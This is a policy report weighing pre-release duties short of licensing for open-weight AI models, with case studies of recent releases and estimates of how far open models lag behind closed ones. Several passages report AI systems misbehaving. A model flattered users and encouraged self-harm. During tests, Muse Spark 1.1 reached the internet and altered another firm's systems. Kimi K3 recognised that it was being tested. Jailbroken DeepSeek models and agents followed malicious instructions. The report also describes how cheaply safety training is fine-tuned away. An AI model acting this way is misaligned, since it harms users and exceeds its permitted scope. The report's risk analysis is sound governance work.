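# Release Mandates Short of Licensing for Open-Weight AI Models

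## Open weights, and the options between free release and licensing

An AI model computes its output, such as an answer to a typed question, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the values of the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A developer can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which is called closed deployment. Or it can post the weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models "open source", though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Users can still run and modify the model with the weights alone.

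A government can let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, or it can forbid publication until an authority approves it, which is licensing. Release mandates, as this report uses the term, fall between the two. They are lighter legal duties that a developer must meet before publishing weights, but they leave the final decision with the developer. They are attractive if they keep much of the protection that a licence gives and restrict openness less. Whether they do depends on some unusual properties of published weights.

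### No recall, and removable safeguards

Someone who has downloaded a model can make a derivative of it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), compressing it, or merging it with another model. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency. The user can also run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot see what it does.

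A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but other copies stay in circulation. Mistral, a French developer, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

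The largest models need substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, which somewhat limits who can misuse them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from open-weight models. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters on their servers to screen inputs and outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes slightly more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and that another managed a similar attack with roughly a hundred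 examples. Those were early models, but in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could still be enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

*The Open-Weight Paradox* also objects that restricting open weights would leave the deeper weakness in place, because researchers have stripped the safeguards from closed models too, through the fine-tuning services that their developers sell. The premise is right, but a company that runs the model itself can screen the data customers submit for fine-tuning, and it can close accounts. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own machines.

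Engineers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, with modest results so far. The best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Keeping the material out of the training data works about ten times better, by one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it may also remove useful abilities.

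### What openness is worth

Open weights let outsiders remove a model's safeguards, but they also let researchers study its internals. Some research on why models behave as they do is impossible without the weights, and so is some replication. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which undermines attempts to reproduce research done on them. Weights alone aren't enough for some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, which requires the training data.

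Open weights also save users the cost of training a model. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing bill for Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million in early-2024 prices, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A start-up or university that downloads weights pays only to adapt and run the model. It also doesn't have to depend on a supplier that might cut off a customer who becomes a rival. This helps competition among firms that build products on top of models, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it does much to reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud providers.

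Local control matters most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending any data to a third party. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models also help people in places without reliable internet, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and security teams that want to run a model on their own infrastructure while responding to an attack.

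Nobody has measured the economic value of open-weight models well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few economic studies of these models and used estimates from related fields instead: a European Commission study that credited open science with €65–95 billion a year of EU output, and an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. These figures make large benefits plausible, but they don't show what a three-month delay in publication would cost, which is the figure needed to judge a release mandate.

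In July 2026 the argument became a public dispute between companies. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) reports that more than 250 organisations besides Nvidia and Microsoft have signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them. Anthropic took the other side, and it also has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that nobody can revoke or update weights after release.

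The two camps are closer than they appear. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The two sides still disagree mostly about what the law should require before publication, and of which models.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

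The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Publishing an open-weight model that could help a criminal does not necessarily make anyone less safe, because the criminal may already have had the same help. For example, if a model provides facts about a pathogen that any web search turns up, the marginal risk from those facts is close to zero.

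Under NTIA's strict definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater when the weights are public than when they are private, greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other technology, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation. The third condition follows from the fact that release cannot be undone, so a rule about publication can do little about models that are already public.

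Kapoor and colleagues turned the concept into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm occurs without open models and what defences exist, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. When they applied it to automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no successful malicious use of open models was known. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model lets an amateur make them of a chosen person on a laptop, and its guardrails are easy to get round.

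The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024 and has held up less well than the procedure used to reach it. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but by 2025, as Casper and colleagues note, closed developers were reporting that their own models were approaching critical risk thresholds.

A marginal-risk test has a weakness when regulators apply it one release at a time. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the chance of some attack by 10% relative to the previous model. Each increase looks tolerable, but after the tenth the chance is more than two and a half times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of such accumulation. NTIA had also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

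NTIA's report, which President Biden commissioned by executive order in October 2023, is the usual starting point for US policy on open-weight models. The agency took 332 public comments and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted then or ever would be. It recommended that the government leave publication unrestricted for the time being, monitor the risks, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. The monitoring would include measuring the open-closed lag, the time between the first closed model with a given capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that lag at under a year.

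NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the chapter on restrictions, lists options that the agency passed over for now: prohibitions, export controls, a mandatory staged release, and government "review and approval of model licenses" before publication. The last could mean a permit to publish, or only official scrutiny of the terms of use that developers attach to their models. Anthony Barrett, a commenter whom NTIA cites, proposed more specifically that developers should first offer restricted access and hold the weights back until enough time has passed without substantial harm.

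NTIA's monitoring plan allowed for compelled audits and disclosures where appropriate. But the agency admitted that most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model's release might arrive only after the release. Duties that apply before publication are one answer to that problem. US policy has not moved far in this direction for open weights; the federal safety review under a 2026 executive order leaves them out, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese trade report.

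### What a licence supplies

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Under approval regulation, a developer applies to an authority and may publish a model only after the authority has completed its examination and given approval. This arrangement provides five things at once, most of which a legislature could provide separately.

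Licensing gives the authority information about the model, because the applicant has to test it and hand over the results. It also gives others time to prepare, because the weights stay private while the authority deliberates. The authority can refuse the release or attach conditions to its approval, such as further filtering of the training data or a limited release first. Licensing also makes a named company responsible for what it declared, and that company can face penalties.

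In most licensed trades, the authority can still act after approval, for example by grounding a pilot or withdrawing a drug. Once weights are published, however, revoking the licence to release them does not remove existing copies. Conditions on later users are also weak. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's own terms of use forbade it. Nearly all the protection from licensing open weights therefore comes before release, which is also when a release mandate operates. This is the main reason to think that a release mandate, though weaker, might protect almost as well as licensing.

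The veto also causes much of the difficulty of licensing. An official cannot undo a mistaken approval of a dangerous model, and nobody will ever observe the benefits lost when a safe model is wrongly refused. In the United States, if weights are speech, a rule that forbids publishing them without approval is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

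### Five weaker duties

Each of the following duties is meant to provide part of what a licence would. A law that imposes one must also specify which models it covers, usually by the computing power used in training or by measured capability.

- A waiting period requires a fixed time to pass between a defined event, such as closed deployment, and publication of the weights. Its purpose is time, though it also yields some information, because faults come to light while the model is in closed use.
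- Third-party evaluation requires a body independent of the developer to test the model before publication. It supplies information.
- Staged release requires the developer to widen access in steps, each depending on what the previous one showed. It keeps the conditions, and with them some time and information.
- A consultation window gives the government, and sometimes chosen defenders such as operators of critical infrastructure, access to the model for a period before release. It supplies information to the people who would have to respond to misuse, and time to act on it.
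- Self-certification requires the developer to declare, in a legally binding statement and without prior approval, that the model meets a standard. With liability behind the statement, it keeps someone responsible.

Mandates short of licensing, by definition, include no power to veto a release. If an independent evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer bound only by a duty to evaluate may still publish the weights. Only fear of liability, concern for its reputation or some other law would hold it back.

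A release mandate differs from a licence in that the developer may eventually publish even if the authority has not responded. For example, a law might give an agency 30 days to examine a model before publication. The law is a release mandate if the developer may publish after those 30 days, whatever the agency thinks. If the developer must wait for the agency's approval, the law requires a licence, even if approval normally takes a week and the statute never uses the word "licence".

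Some release mandates are hard to distinguish from licensing. An agency that can restart the 30-day wait whenever it finds the paperwork incomplete may be able to hold a model back indefinitely. A staged release becomes a licence if an official, rather than the developer, decides whether the first stage went well enough to begin the second. An evaluation with a compulsory pass mark also works as a licence, because whoever sets and grades the test can block the release.

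## What open-weight developers tested and delayed voluntarily, 2024 to 2026

A release mandate adds protection only where it makes developers do something they would not have done anyway. Between 2024 and 2026, several open-weight developers voluntarily tested their models or delayed publishing them, but practice varied widely. OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its safety tests before it published anything, while xAI posted a year-old model with little more than instructions for running it.

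### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and then postponed the release twice. It had planned to release the model before the end of June, but in June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the date to later in the summer because of an unexpected research advance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. In July, a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed it again, saying that the team needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that OpenAI could not retire the model once it was public. The company released it on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks after the second postponement.

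OpenAI judges its models against its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that defines a "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two gpt-oss models fell short of that level in all three areas. To test a worst case, the company then fine-tuned copies of the model to comply with dangerous requests and to get better at biology and hacking, and those copies also stayed below High.

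Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them a draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data, and an hour to question its researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols and replaced an outdated virology test.

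METR (2025) later reported that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that the company could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight adopted and one partly addressed.

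METR's last recommendation, that OpenAI set clear criteria for rating a model High, matters most for anyone considering making the exercise a legal duty. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would have stopped the release, although they can examine how OpenAI measured the model.

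OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models. It first compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight alternative at the time. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally outperformed R1-0528, which had not been fine-tuned in this way. During the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison, found them competitive with its fine-tuned model, and concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the state of the art. The comparison may have understated the rival models' capabilities, because OpenAI ran them without fine-tuning or web browsing on at least one test.

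Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a standard of this kind shifts over time. The gpt-oss case supports their objection. The marginal risk of an unchanged model can fall while its developer waits, because competitors release their own models in the meantime. If every developer judges its releases by marginal risk, the most permissive one sets the standard for the rest.

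### Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta published its Llama models without first offering them as a closed service, but it did test them. Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Meta asked volunteers to plan fictitious chemical or biological attacks with and without the model's help, and reported no significant benefit from the model. It ran a similar trial for hacking. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Framework, under which Meta itself would rate the risk of its models. The framework committed Meta to withhold any model rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing any model rated "critical".

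Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a launch. A delay of several months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found a model dangerous.

*Life After Llama* reports that Meta turned to closed deployment in April 2026 with a new model, Muse Spark, which worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July and version 1.2 on 5 August, according to the developer site Tenten. Meta said it would publish the weights of version 1.2 and did so on 15 October, 71 days after its closed release, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same version.

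Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) briefly describes the safety work. Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, then evaluated it under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. The model card contains detailed results, but Meta said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon", and its announcement names no outside evaluator. The public had a longer wait for the full report than with gpt-oss, and less sign of independent scrutiny.

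*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet during cybersecurity tests and altered another company's internal systems. Irregular, the firm running the tests, had misconfigured the environment. Meta opened version 1.1 to paying developers on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August. Because it had kept the weights closed, Meta could still restrict the model when the public learned of the problem, which would have been impossible if it had published them on 9 July.

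MacCarthy argues from this that publishing weights should not excuse a developer from the testing expected of a closed model. That seems right, and Meta's October statement only partly addresses the point, because readers have to rely on Meta's own judgement that the model passed.

### xAI, Mistral and Amazon

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opens models late. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching the chatbot built on it. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, its best model of the year before, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The notes that came with the weights were mostly about how to run the models.

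xAI's one-year delay in releasing the weights of Grok 2.5 achieved much of what a waiting period is meant to achieve. Users had spent months finding the model's faults, and by August 2025 other developers had published stronger open-weight models, so Grok 2.5 probably added little to what a criminal could already download. However, xAI had made no binding promise to wait, so it could release the weights of a newer model without any delay.

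Two large Western releases came in late 2026. The Next Web reported that Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and, according to The Rundown AI, pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and cost a tenth as much. Such a score helps customers choose a model, but it is weak evidence of what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

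### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The leading Chinese developers have generally published weights at launch or soon after. Özcan and her co-authors write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Some of the published evidence on Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came from its competitor OpenAI, which tested the model on biosecurity questions to judge gpt-oss.

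Governments did much of the remaining testing. The US Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models that had been public for between one and eight months. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. These results can help a business choose a model, but they came too late to influence the models' release.

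Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model 36 days later. CAISI found the model modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1 and heavily censored when users wrote in Chinese. The published findings did not cover the strength of the model's safeguards.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation shows why it matters who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on its own cloud servers, using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and estimated the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make its model look strong. Under a release mandate, a developer would have the opposite incentive, because reporting dangerous skills could bring restrictions. Its self-reported results might then understate what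 the model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability alone and found a smaller gap. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who tried again a few times when V4 Pro refused a task. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

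Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for the later GLM-5.3. These estimates use different tests and reference models, so they don't establish a precise lag between open and closed models, but they suggest that closed models' hacking skills reach the public in well under a year.

### Kimi K3, tested before the weights came out

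In one case, governments published an evaluation before the weights were available. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a closed service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) issued a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills on 23 July.

One test required models to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. A second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

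Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do the same. The network had no defenders and was built to be breakable, so this does not mean the model could break into a well-guarded company. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

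Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models but a real improvement on the open weights already in circulation, so whether these results favored publication depends on which comparison is used. Moonshot released the weights on schedule, on 27 July according to Anzen Research, which audited the model independently.

The assessment also shows that a short window may allow only limited testing. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the 41 browser flaws alone. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on the model once the weights were public.

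Outside groups ran further tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that Irregular ran itself, in which the model was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Anzen Research studied the model's behaviour rather than its skills, and found that the model almost always showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Anzen also warned that some of its refusal figures reflected filters applied by the hosting company. Other evaluators who can reach a model only through someone else's service may also struggle to tell the model's safeguards from the host's.

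The table sets out the main releases in order. "None" in the second column means that the weights came out at launch.

| Model and date of weights | Gap after closed launch | Developer's tests before the weights | Outside evaluator | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | None | Trials of help with hacking and with chemical or biological attacks | Meta ran the trials itself | Meta's paper, at release |
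| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None | Capability benchmarks | CAISI, after release | September 2025 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking, July 2025 | None | Capability benchmarks | OpenAI, after release, for comparison with gpt-oss | August 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | None, after two postponements | Standard tests and worst-case fine-tuning | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, before release | Model card at release; METR's account in October |
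| Grok 2.5, August 2025 | About a year | None announced with the weights | None announced with the weights | Weights and running instructions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | None | Capability benchmarks | CAISI, after release | December 2025 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 11 days | Capability benchmarks | UK AISI and CAISI, before the weights | 23 July, four days before the weights |
| Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | 71 days | Tests under Meta's own framework | None named in the announcement | Model card at release; full report promised |

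### Why developers waited

OpenAI is the only one of these developers that publicly attributed a postponement to safety testing, and some evidence supports its explanation. It revised its tests in response to reviewers, and the 14-business-day limit it set for their recommendations is close to the length of the July postponement, though METR does not date the review. But Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July, just as Altman announced the delay. A strong new rival is a commercial reason to keep working on a model, and OpenAI's statements cannot rule out that this contributed to the delay.

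Meta's ten weeks are harder to interpret. The company gave the open version extra safety training, which takes time, but it also did ordinary engineering work to make the model run quickly on several makers' chips and on Apple desktop computers. Commercial considerations may also have mattered. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before the open release, so by October Meta was no longer giving away its best product. Meta did not say in its announcement which of these considerations determined the date.

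Commercial interest is also the simplest explanation for xAI's practice, since the company can earn little more from a year-old model. Moonshot's 11 days seem to have been a fixed schedule, because the company named the deadline before the governments published their findings, and nothing suggests that a worse result would have changed it.

In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls Chinese developers' open-weight distribution a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the developers have begun to make money from it. The legislators want to promote an American alternative, so they are not neutral, and a national strategy would not explain why a particular company chose a particular release date. But if the report is right about the money, Chinese developers have a growing reason to sell access to a new model before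 releasing its weights, and gaps like Kimi K3's could lengthen without any law requiring it.

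## Waiting periods after closed deployment

Moonshot, Meta and xAI each chose how long to wait between closed launch and publishing weights, and the waits ranged from 11 days to about a year. A mandatory waiting period would set a legal minimum. It is the easiest release mandate to enforce because officials can check compliance by comparing dates, but its effect depends heavily on which event starts the period.

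### The parts of the rule

A statute that sets a waiting period of 90 days after closed deployment needs to define closed deployment, because developers often open a model to some users before a general launch. Z.ai, for example, ran a model anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before confirming that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If anonymous trials count, the waiting period can start before regulators know whose model is in use, and a developer could wait out the period with a dozen friendly customers if private previews count. Counting only from general availability avoids both problems.

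The statute also needs a test for whether two models are the same. Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 additional safety training, so the published weights differed slightly from the ones its customers had been using. If every change restarted the waiting period, developers would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed, so it makes more sense to restart it only for changes that make the model more capable. Smaller models in the same family raise the same question. Z.ai, for example, published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash while still withholding the full GLM-5.3.

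Nobody has derived the right length for a waiting period from evidence. One data point is that Meta disclosed the Muse Spark 1.1 incident 27 days after opening the model to paying developers, by which time a two-week wait would have expired.

A legislature might let the waiting period end early if an independent evaluator finds nothing alarming, or if another developer publishes weights of similar capability. The second exception is based on marginal risk and has the same weakness, because the least careful developer could end the wait for everyone else.

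Extensions are more dangerous to openness, because without a cap they turn a waiting period into a licensing requirement. Anthony Barrett's proposal to NTIA would hold weights back until enough time has passed without substantial harm, but it sets no end date. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, predicted in July 2026 that the US government would ban or "indefinitely delay" open models well above the level of GLM-5.2, and that official reviews would move more slowly for open models than for closed ones. A statute can guard against indefinite delay by allowing only one extension, of fixed length, after a defined event such as a serious incident.

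The last part of the rule covers what the developer does while it waits. Z.ai provided a voluntary example with the full GLM-5.3, which it launched as a closed service on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai screened risky requests to the hosted version and monitored the model's work there. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds.

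KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) confirms that the weights appeared on 28 August. Z.ai described the two weeks as additional time for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A legal waiting period could require such an evaluation and a report of its results. If it required no work during the wait, a developer could comply just by delaying release for 90 days.

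### Two clocks

A "waiting period" may refer to either of two rules. Under an own-model clock, the wait starts when a developer offers its model as a closed service, and the developer may publish that model's weights when the wait ends. Under a frontier clock, the wait starts when any company first deploys a closed model of a given capability. When it ends, any developer may publish the weights of a model at that level.

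The two rules can delay developers by very different amounts. Suppose the wait is 90 days, and three developers plan to publish open models of the same capability 45, 100 and 200 days after the first closed model. A frontier clock delays only the first developer. If each developer must instead deploy its own model closed first, all three are delayed by the full 90 days, assuming each would otherwise have published as soon as its model was ready.

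| Planned publication | Added delay, frontier clock | Added delay, own-model clock |
|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 45 days | 90 days |
| Day 100 | 0 days | 90 days |
| Day 200 | 0 days | 90 days |

One formula covers both rules:

added delay = max(0, T − L)

T is the length of the wait, and L is the lag that would have occurred anyway. Under a frontier clock, L runs from the first closed model of that capability to the planned open release. Under an own-model clock, L runs from the developer's own closed launch to its planned release of the weights. A 90-day own-model clock would have delayed Kimi K3's weights by 79 days, GLM-5.3's by 76, Muse Spark 1.2's by 19 and Grok 2.5's not at all. It would have delayed R1's by the full 90, because DeepSeek published them at launch.

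A waiting period that starts with the closed deployment of a developer's own model also requires every covered developer to run a hosted service or find a company that will. This would be easy for Meta but could be a serious obstacle for a university. Commercial developers benefit from the wait because no rival can host the model during it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that restricted access protects a developer's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a developer's support for a waiting period is weak evidence that it improves safety.

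The frontier clock is less burdensome but harder to administer, since somebody has to decide when a closed model first reached the capability. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Anthropic released those two models 73 days apart, so the choice of test would move the start of a 90-day wait by that much.

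An open model may also be the first to reach a given capability level. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4%, far behind them. A frontier clock, which starts when a closed model reaches the same level, would therefore have started under ExploitBench but not under CyberGym. To work when an open model is first, the clock needs a fallback starting point, most obviously the developer's own closed launch.

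The two clocks also protect in different ways. A frontier clock gives society time to adjust to a capability, since banks and hospitals can learn from a closed model what open ones will soon do, but it provides no experience with the particular model about to become public. An own-model clock does, though it delays release even when similar weights have been available for months.

### How far open models already lag

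Whether a frontier clock would bind depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better, and counted the days since that date. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in a similar earlier calculation for January 2023 to October 2025.

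Epoch AI's test for "not significantly better" is generous. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

Other estimates of the lag differ because they measure different things. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, the estimate of eight to ten months is closer to the real difference in ability.

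yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured from an open model's release date back to the first closed model with at least the same score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 came out 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. This is the L that a frontier clock needs. Epoch AI's daily average also counts the weeks in which an open model ages while closed ones move on, which pushes the figure up. Neither number shows how much better the best closed model is on a given day. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it appeared, and still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

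The lag also varies by skill, as the later entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, show.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capability index, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capability index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 at release | 3.4 months |
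| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
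| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

Every figure in the table is at least 90 days, to within a day or two. A 90-day frontier clock would therefore not delay the typical open release, and a 180-day clock would delay it by about two months if the true lag is four months.

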